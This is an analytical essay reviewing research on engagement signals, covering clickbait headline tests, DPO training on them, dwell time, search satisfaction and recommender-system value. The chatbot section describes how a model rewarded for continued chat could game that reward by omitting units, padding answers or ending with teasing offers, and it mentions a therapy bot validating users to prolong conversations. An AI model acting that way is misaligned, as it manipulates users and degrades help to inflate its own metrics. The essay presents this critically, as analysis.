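Language models have struggled with the same task. A draft by Ye and colleagues reported that models trained on Upworthy's tests picked the winner 82 to 84 per cent of the time, but the published version of *LOLA* describes their accuracy as only marginally better than chance. One difficulty is that many wins are luck. Ye and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in click rate in only 28 per cent of headline pairs.

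### Training a model on the winners

Training a language model on winning headlines therefore gives it noisy data in which certain words are slightly overrepresented. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) tried to improve on this kind of training in *Why it Works*. An abstract of the work under another title, *From What Works to Why It Works*, gives the main results, and Sudhir's (2026) slides, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, present more.

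The standard method they started from was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of winning and losing texts without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but in place of a reward model's score for a text y it puts

β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability the model in training gives to the text, and π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gave it. The developer chooses β, which controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Suppose one kind of headline beats another 80 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the model matches this record once it has quadrupled its odds of writing the winning kind rather than the losing kind. With β at 0.1, it would have to multiply those odds by about a million (4¹⁰).

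After ordinary DPO on Upworthy's headline tests, the model used the word "shocking" in 43.7 per cent of its headlines, up from 0.7 per cent. Sudhir reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, and that the model overused a few words while many rarer ones disappeared.

"Shocking" is among the twenty negative words that Gligorić and colleagues found most often in Upworthy's headlines, and negative words draw slightly more clicks on average. DPO turned this slight advantage into a habit, partly because it counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. The tests cannot show whether the habit would increase clicks, because Upworthy's visitors never saw a site where nearly half the headlines used the word "shocking". There is some reason to doubt it, since Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines drew fewer clicks than its early ones, and they suspect that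 the style worked best while it was new.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to give the model reasons as well as results. It has four steps:

1. A language model built for reasoning reads a small batch of headline pairs and proposes why the winners won. It might suggest that they opened a curiosity gap, centred on a protagonist or included details that mattered to the audience.
2. The researchers test each proposed reason on the whole training set, by checking whether it improves the headlines a model writes.
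3. A search through combinations of the surviving reasons finds the set that works best together.
4. The researchers write this set into the model's instructions and fine-tune it on the winning and losing headlines with those instructions in place.

In their account, β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, while the reasons influence the direction.

The second step is essential because a language model can give an explanation for a difference that is due to chance. Sudhir's example of a winning headline may be such a case. Two headlines for an article on the death penalty drew 19 clicks from 3,017 viewers and 26 from 2,974, and Sudhir attributes the second headline's 38 per cent higher click rate to framing. With so few clicks, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the headlines were equally attractive.

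The remedy improved the headlines. Human evaluators preferred them 38 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for those from ordinary fine-tuning. Clickbait and exaggeration became less common and the vocabulary recovered, although the method did not target any of these directly. The advantage was largest when there was little training data. The researchers also tried reasons from human experts, reasons from a language model that had not seen the tests, and a direct penalty on clickbait, but none of these improved every measure.

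These results show that a model can learn to write attractive headlines without relying on a few crude words, but not that it has learned to value what the article offers, because the reasons explain why people click. For example, a model whose instructions say that curiosity gaps attract clicks may create them more skillfully, but the article may still not satisfy the reader's curiosity.

The death penalty example shows what such training can miss. The losing headline stated that executing someone costs a state $3 million. The winning headline stated that the execution of innocent people was reason enough to end the death penalty, then added "But This?" Readers could learn the cost from the losing headline without clicking, if the figure was correct. Training treats the winning headline as the better one even though it withheld its main point.

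### Clickbait as a matter of degree

In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) try to limit how much headlines withhold. They regard clickbait as legitimate techniques taken too far, and they list ten techniques, each with an acceptable and an excessive form. For example, a headline may leave out some details to invite interest, but it should not hide the essential facts. It may ask a question, but not one that rests on a false premise.

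Their method uses no click data. They took neutral headlines from the news agency Reuters and had a language model exaggerate each one, using up to three of the techniques. On these pairs they trained two small models, one to recognise clickbait and one to recognise the individual techniques. Both learned to judge unfinished headlines, so they can guide a larger model while it writes. For each possible next word, the system calculates

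log p + λ₁T − λ₂C,

where p is the larger model's probability for the word, T is the score for the techniques the user wants, C is the clickbait score, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. With λ₂ at 1, a word that gives a clickbait score of 0.9 has its probability cut by 55 per cent compared with an equally likely word that gives 0.1. The penalty discourages clickbait but does not forbid it.

The clickbait model separated neutral from exaggerated headlines almost perfectly, but only on headlines made in the same artificial way as its training data. Aperstein and colleagues offer a handful of example rewrites from the complete system and leave human ratings and live tests to future work. They conclude that the penalty keeps headlines faithful to the source, but some of their examples suggest otherwise. In one, the original headline is about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract.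 The rewrite without the penalty keeps the sum, while the rewrite with the penalty drops it and adds "at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which the original does not suggest.

A deeper problem is that the clickbait model uses only the headline, while whether a headline is clickbait also depends on the article. "Why did the bridge fall?" is a fair headline for an engineering report and clickbait for a page of photographs, but a score based on wording would be the same for both. Wang and colleagues are better placed to check whether headlines fit their articles because they collected both, but the results they report are about the headlines' attractiveness and wording.

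Neither group measured what readers learned. A researcher could use the same design to measure this, assigning headlines at random and later quizzing everyone who saw them, including the large majority who did not click. Readers who saw the headline with the $3 million figure might well score higher than those who saw the one that drew more clicks.

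## Does time spent reading measure satisfaction?

Readers find out whether a page is what they wanted only after clicking, so search engineers looked for evidence in what people did next. One obvious candidate was dwell time, the time a reader spends on the page before returning to the results. Someone who returns after five seconds probably didn't find what they wanted, while someone who stays for three minutes may have.

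Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, tested whether behaviour could substitute for people's ratings. They recorded people's browser activity at a workplace and asked them to rate the pages they visited and their search sessions as a whole. Behaviour was associated with the ratings. For single pages, the best models combined clicks, time, and how the person left the page or ended the session.

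Clicks alone were harder to trust. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked searchers' eyes and compared their clicks with human judgments of relevance. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased" (*Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, 2007). For example, people tend to click on results near the top of the list.

To correct for this, researchers came to count a searcher as satisfied with a result if they click on it and stay for at least 30 seconds, a rule they trace to Fox and colleagues. The rule is easy to apply to millions of clicks, but it ignores how the visit ended, which Fox and colleagues' best models had included.

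### Why one threshold fails

*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples in which reading time can mislead as a measure of satisfaction. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult page and was dissatisfied. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan, spent 19 seconds on an easy page and was satisfied.

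Kim and colleagues took 7,500 queries from a search engine's logs. The searchers had not said whether they were satisfied, so outside judges looked at each query, the queries before and after it, and the page the person had opened, and rated the person's likely satisfaction on a five-point scale. The top two ratings counted as satisfied, and 82.8 per cent of clicks received one of them. The researchers then dropped satisfied clicks at random until half of the remaining 3,204 clicks were satisfied, so random guessing would be right half the time.

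Their method assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied visits to the same kind of page follow different patterns of time. They described each pattern with a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times:

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k).

Here t is the dwell time, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that helps make the total probability 1. For each kind of page, they fitted one curve to satisfied visits and another to dissatisfied ones. A visit of length t is evidence of satisfaction if the satisfied curve is higher at t.

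The judges could not label enough data for the curves, so Kim and colleagues used another 91,000 clicks and assumed that searchers who rephrased their query after a click had been dissatisfied. The two curves crossed at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and over 200 for difficult ones. They crossed at about 210 seconds for a group of technical pages and much earlier for a group of shopping pages. Dissatisfied visits to difficult pages most often lasted a little over 50 seconds, so the 30-second rule would count many of them as successes.

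Replacing 30 seconds with 160 as the threshold would be a mistake. The crossing point is where dwell time stops counting against satisfaction, and a person may still be satisfied by a shorter visit. The person who found a side dish in 19 seconds, for example, left well before the crossing point for easy pages. If the curves held in the original sample, where most clicks were satisfied, a visit at the crossing point would have an 83 per cent chance of being satisfied.

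The table shows how often different kinds of information predicted the judges' verdict.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Dwell time | 56.8% |
| Dwell time and the modelled curves | 70.0% |
| Features of the query, and the page's topic and difficulty | 73.7% |
| The same features and dwell time | 74.2% |
| The same features, dwell time and the modelled curves | 80.7% |

Dwell time alone predicted satisfaction little better than chance, and adding it to information about the query and page made no significant difference. The modelled curves improved prediction a good deal, but part of the improvement may not come from how long the visitor stayed. The model estimates the curves from features of the page such as its length, and some of its inputs, such as the average satisfied time for a page of that kind, are the same for every visitor.

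It also matters which time is measured. A search engine can record only when the searcher next does something on its own site, so its figure can include time spent checking email. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*, also from 2014 and by the same team, used a browser toolbar to record how long the page itself was open. Satisfied visits averaged 71.5 seconds and dissatisfied ones 67.9, and this time correctly predicted whether the searcher was satisfied in only 50.9 per cent of cases. Adding the time spent on pages reached through links from the first one raised the figure to 60.1 per cent, which suggests that a page can serve a searcher well by quickly leading them to a better one.

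### Liking a story before and after reading it

News readers often have no question in mind when they click, so what they expect from the headline matters more. *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018) found that people's liking for a story changes as they read it, depending on its quality. In a follow-up study, *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 32 people browsed lists of stories from Sogou, a Chinese news feed. When they clicked on a story, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they expected to like it, then rated it again after reading. Three experts had already sorted the stories into high and low quality, marking them down for invented or exaggerated content, vulgarity, imprecise writing and misleading headlines.

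Participants clicked on 36 per cent of the low-quality stories and 31 per cent of the high-quality ones. The gap was wider in a week of the feed's own logs, where the click rates were 15.4 and 8.4 per cent. On the topics that interested participants most, the average rating of low-quality stories fell from 3.49 before reading to 2.99 afterwards, while that of high-quality stories fell only from 3.90 to 3.81. Some of the difference in clicks comes from how quality was defined, since exaggerated headlines attract readers but also counted against a story's quality.

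Dwell time partly reflected this disappointment, because people left low-quality stories sooner. But given one story a participant liked and one they disliked, a model using dwell time would rank them correctly only about 62 per cent of the time. How far people scrolled was slightly more informative, at 64 per cent.

Reading behaviour was also a weak test of quality when Lu and colleagues applied one threshold to everyone. Their best rule, which called a story high quality if the person had read more than 74 per cent of it, was right in 70.8 per cent of cases, compared with 66.9 per cent for calling every clicked story high quality. Comparing two stories opened by the same person worked much better, as the one they read more of was the better story in 80 per cent of pairs. Much of the noise therefore seems to come from differences between readers.

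Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation*, tried to remove those differences. They divided an article's length by its dwell time to get a reading speed, then divided that by the reader's own average speed. In one of their examples, one person kept an article about Kyoto open for 1,320 seconds and another for 59, a 22-fold difference. But the first person averaged 1.19 words per second across articles and the second 13.82. Relative to their own averages, the second person went through the article less than twice as fast as the first.

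In logs from Microsoft News, a measure that Wu and colleagues call "reading satisfaction" improved recommendations slightly. Their system ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for a version that used dwell time and 62.6 per cent for the best system that used clicks alone. This tests how well the system predicts clicks, and Wu and colleagues never asked readers whether they were satisfied.

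The measure also doesn't really capture reading speed. The average in their data was 16.7 words per second, or about 1,000 a minute, which is far too fast for ordinary reading. The calculation uses the whole length of the article, so a person who gives up after two sentences appears to have read it extremely fast. Lu and colleagues counted only the part readers had scrolled through and found that readers went through low-quality stories more slowly. Under their definition, a slow pace is therefore a bad sign rather than a good one.

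People may also spend little time on a good article because they have just read a bad one. *Effects of User Negative Experience in Mobile News Streaming* (2019) examined logs in which users had reported bad experiences with articles. After a bad experience, users spent less time reading, left the app sooner and took longer to come back.

### When a short visit is a success

Even with better thresholds and personal averages, reading time can be misread in two ways. Readers may stay on a page for a long time because they are interested, but also because the text is hard, they can't find what they're looking for or they find it difficult to stop. They may leave quickly because the page was useless or because it answered their question at once.

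The second error is most obvious when nobody clicks. Search engines often show the answer to a simple question above the links, so a person who reads it there has no reason to go further. Search researchers call this good abandonment, and the 30-second rule would miss every case of it. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 estimate that 36 per cent of abandoned searches on American mobile phones were probably good, compared with 14.3 per cent on desktop computers.

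Williams and colleagues asked 60 people to look up simple facts on a phone, such as a sports score or a celebrity's hair colour, and to rate their satisfaction after each task. Of the 607 searches, 576 ended without a click. The researchers estimated how long each person had spent reading an answer from how much of the screen it filled:

reading time = Σ (seconds in view × share of the screen filled).

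An answer that filled half the screen for six seconds and a quarter of it for another four would get 3 + 1 = 4 seconds.

Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, but time spent on each part of the page was more informative. People tended to be more satisfied when they viewed the answers for longer, and mostly less satisfied when they viewed the ordinary results for longer, probably because they were still searching. More swiping also went with dissatisfaction. All these correlations were weak, and those for viewing times were no stronger than 0.15.

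A model that combined these touch and viewing signals with features of the search itself, such as whether the person had rephrased it, correctly told good abandonment from bad in 75 per cent of cases. Without the touch and viewing signals it was right in 73 per cent, and calling every abandoned search a failure would have been right in 68 per cent. The 73 per cent overstates how useful the search features are, because the researchers had labelled every search except the last in a task as dissatisfied, which made rephrasing partly a sign of failure by definition. On 3,489 searches from real logs, labelled by outside judges, the touch and viewing signals made more difference, raising accuracy from 64 to 68 per cent.

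### Conversation length in chatbots

A chatbot is in the same position as a search page that answers the question itself. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol and gets it has no reason to write again. If a developer rewards the model whenever the user sends another message within ten minutes, as Meta's measure of continued chat would, the model gets no reward for this answer. It could get more reward by leaving out the units, because the user would have to ask for them.

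Long conversations are just as ambiguous. A user may go on because the first answer led them to a better question, or because it failed and they have to rephrase the original one. The search studies suggest that these have opposite meanings, since time spent following links from a page was a sign of satisfaction and rephrasing the query was a sign of dissatisfaction. In a chat log both add a message, so a count of messages doesn't distinguish them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that rephrasing is common in chats.

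Reading time is also hard to measure in chat. The gap between an answer and the user's next message includes time spent thinking, typing or doing something else. No message follows the last answer, so the log has no reading time for it, though it may be the one that resolved the user's question. Search engines have the same problem when a searcher visits a page and never comes back, and Kim and colleagues' labelled data left out such visits.

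A chatbot also has more control over these signals than a search engine does. Williams and colleagues avoided signals that the search engine could easily influence. For example, if satisfied users often saw a weather forecast, a system trained on that pattern might start showing forecasts to everyone. The researchers considered dwell time fairly safe because it depends on the user. But unlike a search engine, which links to pages it didn't write, a language model writes its own answers, so it could increase reading time by being wordy, and the number of messages by leaving things out or ending with a teasing offer to say more.

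Conversation length could still be informative if developers compared similar kinds of request. Williams and colleagues found that people who needed more searches to find a fact were less satisfied, but suspected that this would not always hold for people exploring a subject. Similarly, six messages about the boiling point of ethanol suggest a failure, while six about how reefs form may be a good lesson. Developers could ask a random sample of users at the end of a conversation whether they got what they needed, then compare their answers with conversation length separately for each kind of request.

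### Satisfaction as the standard of truth

The survey would still measure only satisfaction, and none of these studies tried to predict more than that. Fox and colleagues and Williams and colleagues used people's own ratings, Kim and colleagues used judges' guesses at such ratings, and Lu and colleagues asked how much people liked a story. None of the studies tested what people knew afterwards, so a participant who believed a wrong answer could still have given it the top rating.

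Satisfaction may even favour answers that teach less. In Williams and colleagues' study, people tended to be more satisfied when they had made less effort (a correlation of −0.65). That is reasonable for someone checking a score, but understanding why a coral needs light takes effort. A reader who works through the explanation may rate it lower than another reader rates a simpler answer that they skimmed and learned less from.

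## What can a recommender system infer about value from behaviour?

Search engines can compare people's behaviour with the questions they typed. Recommender systems choose posts and videos that people didn't search for, so their designers rely more heavily on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what is good for them. On this assumption, a video that people watch to the end is better for them than one they abandon.

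### The case for trusting choices

Users know how tired they are, what they have already read and what else they could be doing, and designers know almost none of this. Choices also take more time or effort than statements. Anyone can say they want more documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists have often trusted choices over statements, because statements may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

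Anyone who wants to override clicks in the name of intellectual value must also answer the moral objection that doing so is paternalistic. If people spend their evenings on celebrity gossip, a company that decides they should have science lectures instead is treating adults like children. The company may be wrong about what they need, and it has interests of its own.

A platform can't avoid influencing choices, since something has to come first in a feed and every setting needs a default. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes an internal Meta document about a setting that hid the number of likes. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72 per cent did so. When it was on from the start, 35 per cent left it on. Many of these people probably never noticed the setting or didn't care about it. If so, their inaction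 is very weak evidence of what is good for them.

People's choices can conflict with their own aims as well as with a designer's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. They also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier.

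### A model with two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a user as two decision-makers. The reflective "system 2" weighs what the next item is worth against other uses of the time, while the impulsive "system 1" reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to system 1, the user continues to the next one before system 2 can decide whether to stop.

Suppose successive items in a feed are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the user, and each takes time the user could have spent on something worth 0.4. The third item is worth less than the time it takes, so the user does best to stop after two, with a net benefit of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. If they view all four on impulse, the net benefit is 1.875 − 1.6 = 0.275, so engagement doubles while the benefit falls by more than half. A fifth item, worth 0.0625, would bring the net benefit down to −0.0625.

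In the main version of the model, the items keep their value until the user has had enough. Three quantities describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another, which the paper calls "moreishness".

With W as the value of the time each item takes, the expected number of items in a session is

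T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the items they see after they have had enough, each of which loses them W and gives them nothing. The user foresees this on average and doesn't open the app if S would be negative.

The table applies the formulas to some invented content, with W set at 1.

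| Content | v | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Interest lasts longer | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Harder to stop | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
| Slower to deliver | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

A platform that records only session length cannot tell whether a rise from two items to three has come with an increase in the user's benefit to 3 or a fall to 1. If the platform keeps making the content harder to stop consuming, sessions lengthen until they reach four items, at which point the user gains nothing from visiting. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, engagement is highest at the setting that leaves the user with no benefit.

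The last row involves no impulse. The user stays because they still want something that the content is slow to provide, as when a long series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. The paper proves that whenever the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or, as in this row, holds people's interest for longer with items of lower value. The second possibility may matter more for explanations, because a padded answer can keep a sensible reader waiting for the point.

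Maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The platform can't tell from session length whether these conditions hold, so it needs other evidence, such as a small survey after sessions. In the model, longer sessions eventually go with greater benefit if interest tends to outlast impulse (q greater than p), and with less benefit if the reverse is true.

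Changing the platform's design could also help show what users value. A reminder to take a break may prompt people who are there on impulse to leave, but it should make little difference to those who are still interested. If autoplay increased viewing of gossip far more than of science videos, the designer could suspect that gossip was harder to stop watching. Both inferences depend on the designer being right about how the feature affects people.

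The model assumes that the reflective system's wishes are the person's real ones, and a defender of revealed preference can object to this. Someone who planned an evening of lectures and watched comedy may have realised they were tired. The objection is weaker when people act against their own impulses, for instance by adding break reminders to their feeds, because those choices reveal preferences too. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more people do this as engagement rises.

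Even a user with no inner conflict may be a poor judge of intellectual value. On reflection, a user can regret spending an hour on gossip, but they cannot regret accepting a false explanation while they still believe it.

### Choices that hide how much people gain

A choice shows which option a person preferred, but not by how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies how much value users lose because of this, assuming they always pick what is best for them. In its model, a platform repeatedly shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same underlying value for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. (This p is unrelated to moreishness.) The model also adds random variation to the value of every option.

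Engagement here is how often the user picks something. If popular items are worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, a user who sees two popular items picks one of them 84 per cent of the time. Suppose niche items are worth 99 to the 1 per cent of users who love them. Showing these users niche items can raise their engagement only from 84 to nearly 100 per cent, because each pick counts the same however much the user gains from it. If these users are few enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never finds out which users would love them.

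The platform can address this by exploring. It starts by showing one popular and one niche item, then updates its estimate of how likely the user is to belong to the niche group. It stops showing niche items once that estimate falls below its starting value. Exploration takes few showings for most people outside the group because they pass over the niche item the first time. When the group is very small, the formulas imply an average of about 1.1 showings per person outside it.

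This policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises users' average benefit by 53.4 per cent when the platform weights the future almost as heavily as the present (a discount factor of 0.99). When the platform considers only the present, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and the benefit rises by 29.3 per cent.

The 53 per cent comes from a few extreme enthusiasts. The model assumes that niche items are worth more to each enthusiast as the group shrinks, so the group's total gain stays about the same. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with other distributions of value, when few enough users found niche items worthwhile. More seriously, they leave inconsistent preferences to future work. If people picked on impulse, the same policy would identify the niche that tempts each person.

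### Whether users can correct the system

Users who notice that a feed recommends things they don't want could try to retrain it by ignoring those items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much patience this takes. In its model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive system decides for how long. One kind of item keeps all users engaged for longer. Some users prefer that kind, but others would benefit more from the less engaging kind. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement, and it has to infer which type of user it is serving.

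A user who would gain more from the less gripping kind can reveal this by refusing the gripping item, but then gets nothing on that turn. If the algorithm's default favours the gripping kind strongly enough, refusing is worthwhile only for users whose horizon, roughly the number of recommendations ahead that they take into account, is longer than

r_b/(r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the benefit of the better item and r_a that of the gripping one. If these are 1 and 0.8, a refusal loses 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on each later turn, so the user has to look more than five recommendations ahead. A less patient user goes along with the gripping items, and the algorithm keeps supplying them.

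A button for showing disinterest reduces this burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the gripping item holds people twice as long as the other and the nuisance is set at 0.1, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5 under Shirali's formula. The button helps because users can show what they want while giving up less of the content offered to them.

Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A student may benefit from a long conversation while an engineer wants a quick answer, and a therapy chatbot that keeps validating its users may keep them talking longer while delaying their progress. The model probably understates the burden, because it assumes that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves and that users know what each kind of item is worth to them. The assumption about users often fails when someone wants to understand a subject, because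 they can't tell in advance which explanation will help.

Few people use such controls. Most of the platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that no more than a few per cent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts.

### Comparing a feed with what users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested how far a real feed matched its users' stated preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each person's browser collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

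They rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological set, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (by 0.24).

The difference in ratings was small, but the difference in use was large. According to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people in a long-running Twitter experiment who got a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Greater use doesn't prove that people liked each tweet much better, though a feed could be worth more because it offers more tweets of the same quality.

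Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person, by choosing the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People may sincerely want to hear from those who agree with them, so asking them what they want can produce a feed where they see few challenges to their mistakes. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets per person, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

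A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), suggests which behaviours cause the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 Americans on X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or personal security, and compared these with the values participants said they held.

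Posts from the accounts participants followed tended to match participants' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking amplified correlated at −0.15 with participants' own. The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies were almost uncorrelated with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them. They haven't tested this causally, and their evidence on personal engagement comes from only 149 participants, who rarely replied.

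This result complicates a view common at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, that high-effort engagement is worth more than low-effort engagement. Participants meant that it better predicts whether people keep using a platform. A reply takes more effort than a like and may well predict future use, but that doesn't mean the person was glad to see the post.

### What platforms learned from surveys and quality scores

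Platforms have tried to correct for such problems by adding other signals. Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and combined their experience with public and leaked evidence.

Some platforms score the items themselves, using paid raters or a model trained on their ratings. YouTube began showing people fewer videos that it judged to be trash or tabloid-style. Three weeks later they were watching 0.5 per cent less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group that kept the old ranking. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some quality scores, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

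In both cases, a test of a few weeks would have favoured the worse content. Developers who compare two versions of a chatbot for a fortnight could make the same mistake. The results after three months or two years still measure engagement, so they show that people eventually tire of low-quality content but don't show that people learned more without it.

Platforms can also ask people about particular items, for example whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms were already doing this. A platform can put the question to a random sample of users, whereas a minority of very active users produce most likes and clicks. In a 15-day test on Facebook, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

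The main weakness of surveys is that they produce very little data. A platform can ask about only a tiny share of what people see. Many people ignore the question, so those who answer may not be typical even when the platform chooses whom to ask at random. To rank everything else, the platform trains a model to predict how people would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4 per cent of the variation. Such models also use engagement data, which can bring back some of the bias the survey was supposed to remove.

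The wording of the question also affects the answers. Several platforms found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it, and neither question measures whether they understood it.

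In a 2022 experiment that came closer to inferring value, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked those posts lower. Users then rated posts 3.3 per cent higher for being worth their time and 3.9 per cent higher for helping them understand political issues. Inflammatory viral posts also became 8 to 10 per cent less common. The result for understanding is encouraging, but it reflects whether users felt they had learned, because nobody tested what they knew.

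Surveys about a platform as a whole are less useful for choosing between versions. Most changes to ranking affect overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect, and broad outcomes such as well-being typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

Dropping personalised ranking isn't clearly better. When researchers gave Facebook users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time on the site fell by 20 per cent, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent. The ordinary feed ranked posts using quality scores as well as predicted engagement, so removing the ranking also removed the quality scores.

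Advertising gives companies a reason to resist any change that reduces use, but some improvements may have little effect on use. Milli and colleagues describe an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts.

### Inferring benefit from return visits

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective system alone decides whether to open the app, so visits should be a better sign of benefit than session length. The table above shows two ways a session can grow from two items to three. If interest lasts longer, everyone whose time is worth less than 2 per item still visits, but if the content is harder to stop consuming, only people whose time is worth less than 1.33 per item do. A platform whose sessions get longer while fewer people visit has reason to suspect that its content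 has become more moreish.

Agarwal and colleagues (2024) build what they call a "System-2 recommender" on this idea. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the preprint of their Twitter audit, that the system uses the timing of users' returns to estimate whether recommendations suit their deeper preferences. It models these return times with a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen.

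*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses the same kind of model and explicitly assumes that a user's rate of interaction with a platform falls naturally over time and rises with each useful recommendation. In the model, a user comes back sooner if an item's usefulness exceeds the natural decline, and eventually leaves if recommendations regularly fall short. This is a reasonable starting point, but the model can't provide evidence for the link between usefulness and return visits because it assumes that link.

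Return visits can be a poor sign of value because habit also brings people back. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit formation may play a major part in overuse, but their model leaves it out. They point out that a link from a friend can draw someone in before the reflective system can intervene. A notification may do the same.

Return visits are also hard to credit to a particular item, because a user who comes back on Tuesday may have seen a hundred posts on Monday. The platforms at the workshop had a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to tell which kinds of engagement lead to long-term use, because experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary logs don't separate the effect of the content from differences between users.

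For explanations, a return visit may even be a sign of lower value. A reader who only half understood how reefs form may come back the next day to ask again, which a reader who understood would not need to do.

### Calibrating many behaviours against one trusted signal

A platform could instead use one rare, trusted signal to work out what the common ones mean. Milli and colleagues did this in their earlier work at Twitter, with data from millions of users. Their trusted signal, or "anchor", was the "See less often" button. They assumed that a person who pressed it on a tweet almost certainly did not value that tweet.

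In its simplest form, the reasoning comes down to one ratio:

P(not valued | behaviour) = P(button | behaviour) / P(button | not valued).

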